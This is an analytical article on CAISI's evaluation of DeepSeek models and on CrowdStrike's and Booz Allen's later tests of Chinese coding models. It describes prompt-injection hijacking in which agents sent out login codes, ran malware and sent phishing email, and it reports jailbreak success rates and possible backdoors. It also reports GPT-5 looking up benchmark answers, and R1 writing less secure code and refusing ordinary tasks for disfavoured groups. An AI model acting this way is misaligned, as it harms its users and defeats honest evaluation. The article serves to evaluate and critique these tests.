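On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a 69-page evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously made a comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models. CAISI tested for some of the weaknesses that security firms had reported the previous winter. Unlike those firms, CAISI had no product to sell, but its instructions already treated Chinese AI as an adversary's technology.

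Those instructions came from the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) of 23 July. In a passage on free speech and American values, the plan told CAISI to study whether leading Chinese models followed Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". In a passage on national security, it told CAISI to look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a model). CAISI also had to assess the systems' capabilities and how widely people used them. Its report therefore covers hacking, mathematics, prices, download counts and politics.

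The plan treated developers in the two countries differently. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but the only partners it named for evaluating adversaries' systems were national security agencies. The plan also called for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector through existing channels for software flaws, to help protect American infrastructure.

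CAISI's publication of its test findings later became contentious. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing them. CAISI (2026) still published an assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that July. The government has since renamed the body, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties regarding adversaries' systems, including searching them for backdoors.

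### The models and their scores

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and the newer V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The only American open-weight model tested was gpt-oss, so comparing DeepSeek's models with it is the best way to check whether a weakness is particular to DeepSeek or common to open-weight models.

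NIST announced that the best American model had beaten V3.1 on almost every benchmark. In its later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published separate scores for most of the models on eight benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 36.7 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
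| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54.8 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

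GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three. In September 2025 businesses could download both V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and V3.1 did better on six of the eight. The two benchmarks where gpt-oss did better both test hacking, and its lead on one of them, Cybench, was about four of the 40 tasks, which could easily be chance.

The size of the American lead also depends on the subject. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a range of 20% to 80%. These are relative differences. For example, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the Cybench tasks and V3.1 solved 40.0%, so GPT-5 solved about 84% more. On MMLU-Pro, the best American score was only about 1% higher than V3.1's. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick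 says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) nonetheless described the American lead in general as 20% to 80%.

A little of GPT-5's score on Cybench may have come from cheating. When CAISI examined records of Cybench runs, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Those three cases could account for at most 7.5 percentage points of the 33.5-point gap between GPT-5 and V3.1.

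CAISI found that GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. It also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### How CAISI tested for agent hijacking

CAISI tested for hijacking with AgentDojo, a public testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, explains how its staff worked with the framework.

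The testers place an agent in a simulated setting, such as an office with email and shared files, and give it tools to act there. They assign it an ordinary task on behalf of its user. In the data the agent will read during the task, they plant an instruction to do something else, such as sending the user's login code to a stranger. If the agent, working on its own, carries out the planted instruction, the testers record a successful hijacking.

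AgentDojo's three other settings are travel booking, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. CAISI had added more damaging tasks to the framework before it tested DeepSeek. One planted instruction was to download and run an untrusted program. Others were to send out all of the user's cloud files and to email a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials, all in simulation.

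NIST's headline result was that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than American frontier models. This ratio is hard to interpret because NIST's announcement does not give the two averages behind it. Rates of 60% and 5% would produce the same ratio as rates of 12% and 1%, but a business would reasonably react to them very differently.

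Results for individual tasks suggest that DeepSeek's rates were high. TechRepublic reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for the American models. In another set of tests, according to Daily Security Review, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, so a ratio can't be calculated. The percentages are more useful than the ratios because an agent that tries to send out login codes in more than a third of attacks is unsafe to leave alone with an inbox, however other models perform.

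American models would not be safe at a 4% rate either, because an attacker can keep trying. In CAISI's experiments for the January article, five planted tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeating each attack 25 times raised the average to 80%. Some tasks succeeded far more often than others.

The same experiments are a reason to be cautious about the comparison between countries. The strongest existing attack worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases, but the rate rose to 81% when CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks specifically for that model. A low score against familiar attacks may therefore mean only that a developer has trained its model to resist them. The 12-fold difference would be firmer evidence if it were known that CAISI's testers put equal effort into attacking each model, but NIST's announcement does not describe how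 they divided their effort.

DeepSeek's agents were probably much easier to hijack than the American ones, but a later public competition makes it likely that the American agents would also have been hijacked under heavier attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and that every model failed at least once. The models still differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often also worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

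### Jailbreaks and the missing figure for gpt-oss

CAISI tested the models with openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, on requests that included phishing and malware. These ranges probably cover other DeepSeek models or particular kinds of request, since 94% is just below the DeepSeek range.

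This result is in some ways more worrying than the 100% Cisco reported for R1 in January. Cisco's program could keep searching until it found a jailbreak that worked, whereas CAISI's testers used a technique already in circulation, which an attacker with little skill could copy. R1-0528 was also an update to R1 that DeepSeek released after the winter's reports, and a well-known technique still worked on it.

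It is less clear how much of the gap comes from open weights. CAISI could run only DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss from local weights. The other three American models ran through OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, where any filters would have lowered their rates. A separate result for gpt-oss would allow a comparison with DeepSeek's models without this difference.

NIST's announcement averages the American models into a single figure without listing them. If gpt-oss was one of four models given equal weight, its rate was at most 32%, because four rates that average 8% add up to 32%. If TechRepublic's range refers to individual models, the limit falls to 12%. Either limit is far below DeepSeek's 94% and would mean that a developer can release weights with much stronger refusals than DeepSeek did. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the announcement provides no evidence about its refusals.

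In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford says the larger version of gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, but he gives no measurements. He may have had a stronger attack in mind than CAISI's. Anyone with the weights can also retrain gpt-oss to remove its refusals, so a low compliance rate in this test would show little beyond resistance to existing jailbreaks.

### Scoring political answers

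CAISI wrote its own test for the political part of its mandate because no standard one existed. According to Daily Security Review, the models answered 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in their own words. CAISI compared the answers with lists of CCP positions that it considered inaccurate or misleading.

CAISI explained the score in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, where it referred readers to the DeepSeek report for details of the method. The score is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. For example, if CAISI lists five talking points for a question and an answer agrees with one of them, that answer scores 20%. The model's overall score is the average over all the questions.

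TechRepublic reported that V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2% to 3%. It described these figures as percentages of responses. If CAISI used the same definition as in its later test, however, the 12% means that V3.1's answers in Chinese endorsed an average of 12% of the listed points, not that 12% of the answers were propaganda.

NIST's headline, that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such narratives as the American ones, fits V3.1's answers in Chinese, where the ratio is between four and six, better than its answers in English, where it is about two. For an American company whose customers write in English, V3.1 would have endorsed two or three more talking points in every hundred than American models would. CAISI also found a difference between languages when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. That model scored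 about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, though CAISI warned that these scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

Other researchers have found that DeepSeek's political answers vary by language. The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake describes an audit by Policy Genome, which asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin positions. Seven questions are far too few to estimate a rate, but the results make it less likely that the pattern comes only from how an American agency chose its questions.

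The results depend heavily on CAISI's lists of questions and talking points, so anyone who wants to dispute the score needs to see both. The date of an event is usually easy to check, but deciding whether an account of Taiwan's history is misleading can be partly a political judgement, and in this case one government was judging another's account. As Hartford complains, the test also did not measure American bias. The American models answered the same questions about China, and there was little reason to expect them to repeat Chinese official views. A fair comparison of political bias would need questions on which the US government has a position to defend. The government had asked CAISI to examine political answers only from Chinese models, and dealt with ideological bias in American models separately, through rules on what federal agencies may buy.

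This finding is stronger because CAISI ran the weights locally, without any filter that DeepSeek's own service might apply to comply with Chinese law. The tendency must therefore come from the weights, so a business that downloads the model gets it too.

### "American vs. adversary AI"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees NIST, called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". In his statement for NIST, he said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X quoted by Tom's Hardware, he added that adversaries' control of AI posed serious risks to American security.

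The scores support part of this. GPT-5 was clearly the strongest model tested, and DeepSeek was far behind it at hacking. But "dominates" is much too strong for the rest of the table, in which V3.1 usually beat OpenAI's open-weight model and sometimes beat the best Anthropic model tested. CAISI also tested only one foreign developer, leaving out Alibaba, Moonshot AI and France's Mistral, so the results cannot show that relying on foreign AI in general is dangerous.

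Lutnick also conflated performance with safety. A poor result in a mathematics contest makes a model less useful, but not dangerous. The evidence of danger comes from the hijacking test, and it supports a more limited warning that a business should not give a DeepSeek agent access to its email or credentials without extra protection. As for control, DeepSeek cannot monitor or switch off a copy that an American company runs on its own computers. It could no longer change that copy after the release, although the political answers show that some of its influence remains in the weights.

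In Washington, people mostly read the report as Lutnick had presented it. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared Chinese models to the telecoms company Huawei "on steroids". *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from the think tank FDD, was a little more cautious, judging that the United States appeared to be winning for now.

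### The critics' objections

Hartford called the report a "political hit piece" and wrote the most detailed attack on it. He makes models without refusals, such as Dolphin, and publicly supports open-source AI, so he was unlikely to regard weak refusals as a serious fault. Several of his objections still deserve an answer.

He objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. This is only partly true of the DeepSeek report. Tom's Hardware names seven public benchmarks in it, as well as AgentDojo, and CAISI has publicly released its additions to AgentDojo. There is also a good technical reason to keep some tests private, because a model may have seen public questions and their answers during training, or may find the answers online as GPT-5 did. For this reason, CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 included two benchmarks that it described as held-out and uncontaminated.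 This is a good defence of private programming tests, where a correct answer is rarely in dispute, but a weaker one for the political test, where outsiders most need to see how CAISI decided what counted as misleading.

Hartford also objects to the choice of American models, asking why CAISI did not test other open models such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon, which he suggests would have shown the same weaknesses. He overlooks that gpt-oss, which he elsewhere calls easy to jailbreak, was in the test. But he has a point about Llama, since Cisco had jailbroken a Llama model on 96% of its requests in January. Including Llama would almost certainly have raised the American models' average of 8%. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that xAI's Grok was also missing. CAISI chose models from two of the American developers that had done most to resist jailbreaks,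 so its results compare DeepSeek with those models rather than with American AI as a whole.

A smaller problem is that CAISI's results were already one version behind, because DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in the same week as the report. Any evaluation of fast-changing products will have this difficulty, and CAISI described its findings as preliminary and limited to the areas it tested.

Hartford says that CAISI gave no method for its cost comparison. Daily Security Review, however, reports that CAISI explained why it had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the comparison's limits. TechRepublic adds that the calculation covered whole tasks, including retries and tool use, and not just the price per word. The finding no longer held in CAISI's 2026 evaluation, where DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's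 *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Hartford also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's own service, which sends users' data to servers in China, and a downloaded model, which does not. He invites readers who run the weights at home to monitor their network connections and confirm that nothing leaves the machine. He is right about this, and a national security warning that cites download figures can easily give the wrong impression. But his test would not detect the problem that CAISI found. A model that only answers questions sends nothing, but an agent with access to email can send a password to a criminal if it follows a planted instruction, wherever the weights are running.

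Hartford's last main objection is that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware. NIST did not claim to have found any, but the White House had asked CAISI to consider the possibility, so readers who knew the mandate might have assumed that the report confirmed it. Hartford also concludes that the weights are harmless because they are only data, which does not follow. A model could have a planted tendency to give bad answers when a particular subject comes up, and this would produce no suspicious network traffic. To rule this out, testers would have to search for the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks are not designed to do that, so CAISI's results leave the question of backdoors open.

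### Notice to DeepSeek, and its silence

NIST's announcement mentions no notice to DeepSeek before publication and quotes no comment from the company. By contrast, CAISI reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI privately. The difference is partly practical, since OpenAI could fix its product for every user at once, while DeepSeek could not recall downloaded copies. But advance notice would have let DeepSeek check CAISI's results on its own models, correct any errors and add protection to its app, and it would have taken CAISI very little effort.

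The published material helped DeepSeek's engineers repeat some of CAISI's tests, since they could run AgentDojo with CAISI's additions and try well-known jailbreaks on R1-0528. They would have had more trouble repeating the political test and any hijacking attacks that CAISI had not released. The report was more useful to American businesses, which learned that a DeepSeek agent needed outside safeguards before it handled untrusted data.

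Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government is known to have replied publicly to the report, and the articles in Axios, TechRepublic and Tom's Hardware do not quote a reply. Three months earlier, after an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military, a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman called the claim a "slander and smear", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025). The spokesman could simply deny that accusation, but responding to an attack success rate requires a technical answer, and the US government had not given DeepSeek any obvious place to send one.

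## CrowdStrike's test of code written by DeepSeek-R1

Most earlier tests measured how DeepSeek's models behave under attack. On 20 November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike published a study of the code R1 writes in response to ordinary requests. The firm asked R1 for programs such as a page that handles payments, and mentioned who would use them. When the users were Tibetans, Uyghurs or followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1's code more often had serious security flaws.

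Among the published tests of Chinese models, this one comes closest to an incident report. A programmer at a Tibetan bank could have run into the fault during ordinary work and might never have noticed it. The result is still a test finding, because the researchers are the only people known to have received the code. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its monitor, nonetheless classes it as an incident and calls the flawed code a "realized harm". This case better fits "hazard", the term for potential harm in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

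### How CrowdStrike ran the test

CrowdStrike ran the full R1 from its weights, as CAISI had done with DeepSeek's models. CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They began each task with a line telling the model that it was a coding assistant, and usually added a phrase about the customer. The phrase could name a type of organisation, a place or group, or both.

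CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of this line, including one with nothing added. The published list is consistent with 12 general settings (one of them blank), each used alone or with one of eight places or groups, plus 13 named organisations on their own (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). The team sent each of the 50 tasks with every version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model (121 × 50 × 5).

A second AI model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its scoring, a person scored 85 random answers. The second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

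When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a rate of 16% for one Western open-weight model, so R1's baseline was nearly as good.

### From 19% to 27.2%

When the line mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share of vulnerable answers rose to 27.2%, which is 8.2 percentage points above the 19% baseline. CrowdStrike described this relative increase of 43% (8.2 ÷ 19) as "almost 50%".

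Part of the increase was unrelated to Tibet. CrowdStrike had given its early results to *The Washington Post*, and the extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If both figures come from the same runs, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%.

Each version of the line produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers and 22.8% is 57. If mentioning Tibet made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The gap between 27.2% and the 19% baseline is about 20 answers, which would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Both calculations are rough because they treat the answers as independent, when five came from each task.

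A 3% probability would be fairly good evidence from a single planned comparison, but CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline. Even if none of the added phrases had an effect, three or four versions would probably differ from the baseline by that much in either direction. CrowdStrike also chose which result to publish. Uren suspected it of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results" and assumed that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan customers were lower.

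CrowdStrike's broader claim could still be right. If the count above is correct, Tibet appears in 12 versions, or 3,000 answers. Comparing those with answers for the same 12 settings with no place named could detect an increase of about two percentage points. CrowdStrike wrote that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to "significantly less secure code", and it may have combined the results in this way. But it did not publish the combined rates or say whether it had adjusted for the number of comparisons.

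If the judge was equally likely to be wrong about secure and vulnerable answers, its errors matter less than they might seem to, because they would have made the gap in vulnerability rates look smaller than it was. Suppose it was wrong about 9% of each. A true rate of *p* would then produce a reported rate of 0.91*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*), so reported rates of 19% and 27.2% would mean true rates of about 12% and 22%.

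A more serious problem is that the judge was a language model and may have been harsher on code that mentioned Tibet. If it wrongly flagged 18% of secure answers for Tibet and 9% of the others, that would explain the whole difference. A person checked 85 answers, but that is too few to rule this out, because it is less than one for each version of the line.

### Refusals and a website for Uyghurs

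R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. This is CrowdStrike's most reliable result, since the gap is far too large to be chance and a refusal is easy to recognise. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then refused in a single sentence. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concluded that it must be in the model's weights, because there was no outside filter.

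In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community centre. The site worked, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request, and every resulting site had severe flaws. In 35% of the repeats, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. A similar request for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, though CrowdStrike considered them much less severe. It published no counts for the football site, so the size of the difference is unknown.

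### Side effect or sabotage

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that the fault was a side effect of political training. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area changes its behaviour in others. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with bad things, which may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to determine the cause.

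Two months earlier, according to Slashdot's extract, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts had offered more possible explanations, including deliberate sabotage on government orders and poor training data from regions such as Tibet.

The results fit a side effect of training better than sabotage. A saboteur would not want R1 to refuse nearly half of Falun Gong's requests, because a refusal sends the customer to another model. An attacker also could not rely much on an increase of a few percentage points in flawed code. And the highest rate of flawed code that the *Post* reported, 42.1%, was for industrial control systems run by the Islamic State, which many countries besides China oppose. R1 may write worse code for groups that its training text describes as dangerous. Ruling out sabotage would require evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model.

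The test is less useful for judging whether poor training data explains the results. Apart from the United States, every place or group on CrowdStrike's list was politically sensitive. A neutral place with a small software industry, such as Bolivia, would have helped show whether R1 reacts to politics or to unfamiliar customers.

Details about a user can also affect code from American models. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss with descriptions of 18 imaginary users who differed in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, Gemini's code was correct slightly less often with these descriptions than without them, and gpt-oss's slightly more often. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern. This makes it a little less likely that just any irrelevant detail would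 have produced CrowdStrike's result, although the study used programming puzzles, which offer fewer chances for security flaws than a payment page.

Some of the coverage was much more certain about intent than CrowdStrike was. The title of FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) suggests a motive that CrowdStrike had called unlikely. FDD also wrote that R1 added the vulnerabilities after it had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike had said this about the refusals, not the flaws. VentureBeat wrote of DeepSeek's censorship, "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." It also reported that the flaws disappeared when the researchers made the website request neutral, but CrowdStrike had found some in the football site.

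### An attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, describes four attempts by the researcher and a colleague to reproduce the effect. They first copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its phrases and a control, using 20 tasks and five runs of each. They then replaced the AI judge's five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. Next they tested whether R1 became worse at programming in general. Finally, they ran 282 tasks from a test set that CrowdStrike had helped to create, and replaced the AI judge with software that scans code for known flaws. They noticed no difference in any of the four attempts.

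This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The first attempt had 100 answers for each phrase, and a test of that size would miss a real increase from 19% to 27% about seven times in ten. The judge in that attempt also rated about 85% of R1's answers as vulnerable even when the prompt had no sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase. The researchers said they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

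They also had trouble getting R1 to refuse. In one set of programming problems, R1 kept working for a company that promoted Falun Gong and refused only when they linked the company to terrorism. Differences in hosting might explain some of the disagreement. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. That audit did not test code, but its findings are a reason to check CrowdStrike's results on more than one host.

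### Booz Allen's test of newer models

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a similar test, using the same format for the opening line. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The first results column shows how much the vulnerability score changed when the customer was a US federal agency. The second shows how often each model refused US government tasks involving subjects sensitive in China.

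| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Only Qwen's score changed sharply, and the score of DeepSeek's newer model barely changed. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's. Booz Allen nonetheless concluded that a model's country of origin affects the quality of its code, which a test with only one American model cannot establish.

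The samples also seem to have been small. According to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. An even split among five models and 27 versions of the opening line would give seven or eight scored runs per combination. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it gives no margin of error for the 130%.

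Its test of refusals had a better design because it paired tasks about China with matching tasks about Russia, such as detecting Chinese and Russian state hackers. A model that refuses only the China version is reacting to China and not to the US government. But the appendix says every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", which contradicts DeepSeek's average refusal rate of 8%.

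Booz Allen acknowledged that it had no proof of intent, but it wrote in its press release (Booz Allen, 2026) that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code", and obfuscation usually means deliberate concealment. CrowdStrike's earlier results make a general plan to sabotage American software less likely, because R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

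Two outside researchers gave Fox News different assessments. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence did not support the report's stronger claims, and that a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a model that they worked for the FBI. Lennart Heim found the study credible but considered deliberate triggers "pretty implausible". He thought the flaws were a side effect of political training and probably made little difference in practice.

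Heim also answered Olejnik's point about unnatural prompts. An AI agent working on existing software reads its files, and a licence notice at the top may name the agency that owns them, so the user would not have to mention the government. Neither CrowdStrike's main test nor Booz Allen's chart measured this, because both put the customer's identity in the opening instructions.

CrowdStrike advised companies to test any coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they plan to use it, but Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services and does technology work for the government, called for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. The evidence supports CrowdStrike's advice better, because the proposed ban would exclude Kimi, which wrote the most secure code in Booz Allen's test.

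### Whether DeepSeek knew

CrowdStrike's post does not mention any warning to DeepSeek. The firm shared its findings "exclusively with The Washington Post", according to OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors*, and the newspaper published them on 16 September 2025, two months before the full study. The *Post* asked DeepSeek for comment and had received no reply when Tom's Hardware covered the story. DeepSeek also did not respond to Fu (2025) for *DeepSeek Has 'Kill Switch' to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored*. None of the four Chinese developers in Booz Allen's test answered Fox News's request.

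CrowdStrike published the opening line and a list of the added phrases, so DeepSeek could have repeated part of the study. CrowdStrike did not publish the full set of tasks, the judge's instructions or the rate for each phrase. Sending these to DeepSeek privately would have carried little risk, since they are not a way to bypass a safeguard.

As with agent hijacking, the people at risk were the model's own users, so a public warning could help them. A Uyghur or Tibetan organisation that read the study could have its code checked or choose another model. The warning also applied to users of the smaller, Llama-based version of R1, which CrowdStrike found often showed even stronger biases.

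## American and British government tests of later Chinese models

In the year after its first report, on DeepSeek, CAISI published five more reports on Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI. These were shorter than the DeepSeek report, and their main subject gradually shifted from politics and price to hacking ability.

The December 2025 report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking still resembled the DeepSeek one. CAISI ran benchmarks, repeated its test of answers to political questions, and counted downloads. In the first month after each model's release, people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face a tenth as often as R1 and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi outscored gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks and narrowly beat GPT-5 in one mathematics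 contest.

CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July, and on GLM-5.3 in September. In early December, NIST's news list showed no report on Kimi K3.1 Pro or on any of Alibaba's Qwen models. CAISI may have tested them without publishing the results.

### A single score for each model

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. The method, item response theory, comes from human examinations. When many students answer the same questions, their results show both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

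*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then e^(θ − δ), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales the scores so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400).

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of about 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Opus 4.6 therefore has a 76% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. The same gap changes the percentages less at the extremes, raising a 90% chance to about 97% and a 5% chance to about 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

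The formula assumes that a model with a higher score is more likely to solve any given task, whatever the subject. Real models are better at some subjects than others, so the score depends on the mix of tests. CAISI weighted five subjects equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

### The eight-month lag

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, and concluded that V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months.

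Random error cannot explain the disagreement. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the best American score had risen by roughly 460 points in eight months. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
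|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (translating software) | private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
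| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests and was about level with it in science. It trailed overall only because of its scores in the other three subjects. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the results on the rest.

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks for its own report, so it could have chosen flattering ones. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the same suspicion about its own tests. However, CAISI's chart contrasting its findings with DeepSeek's shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell behind.

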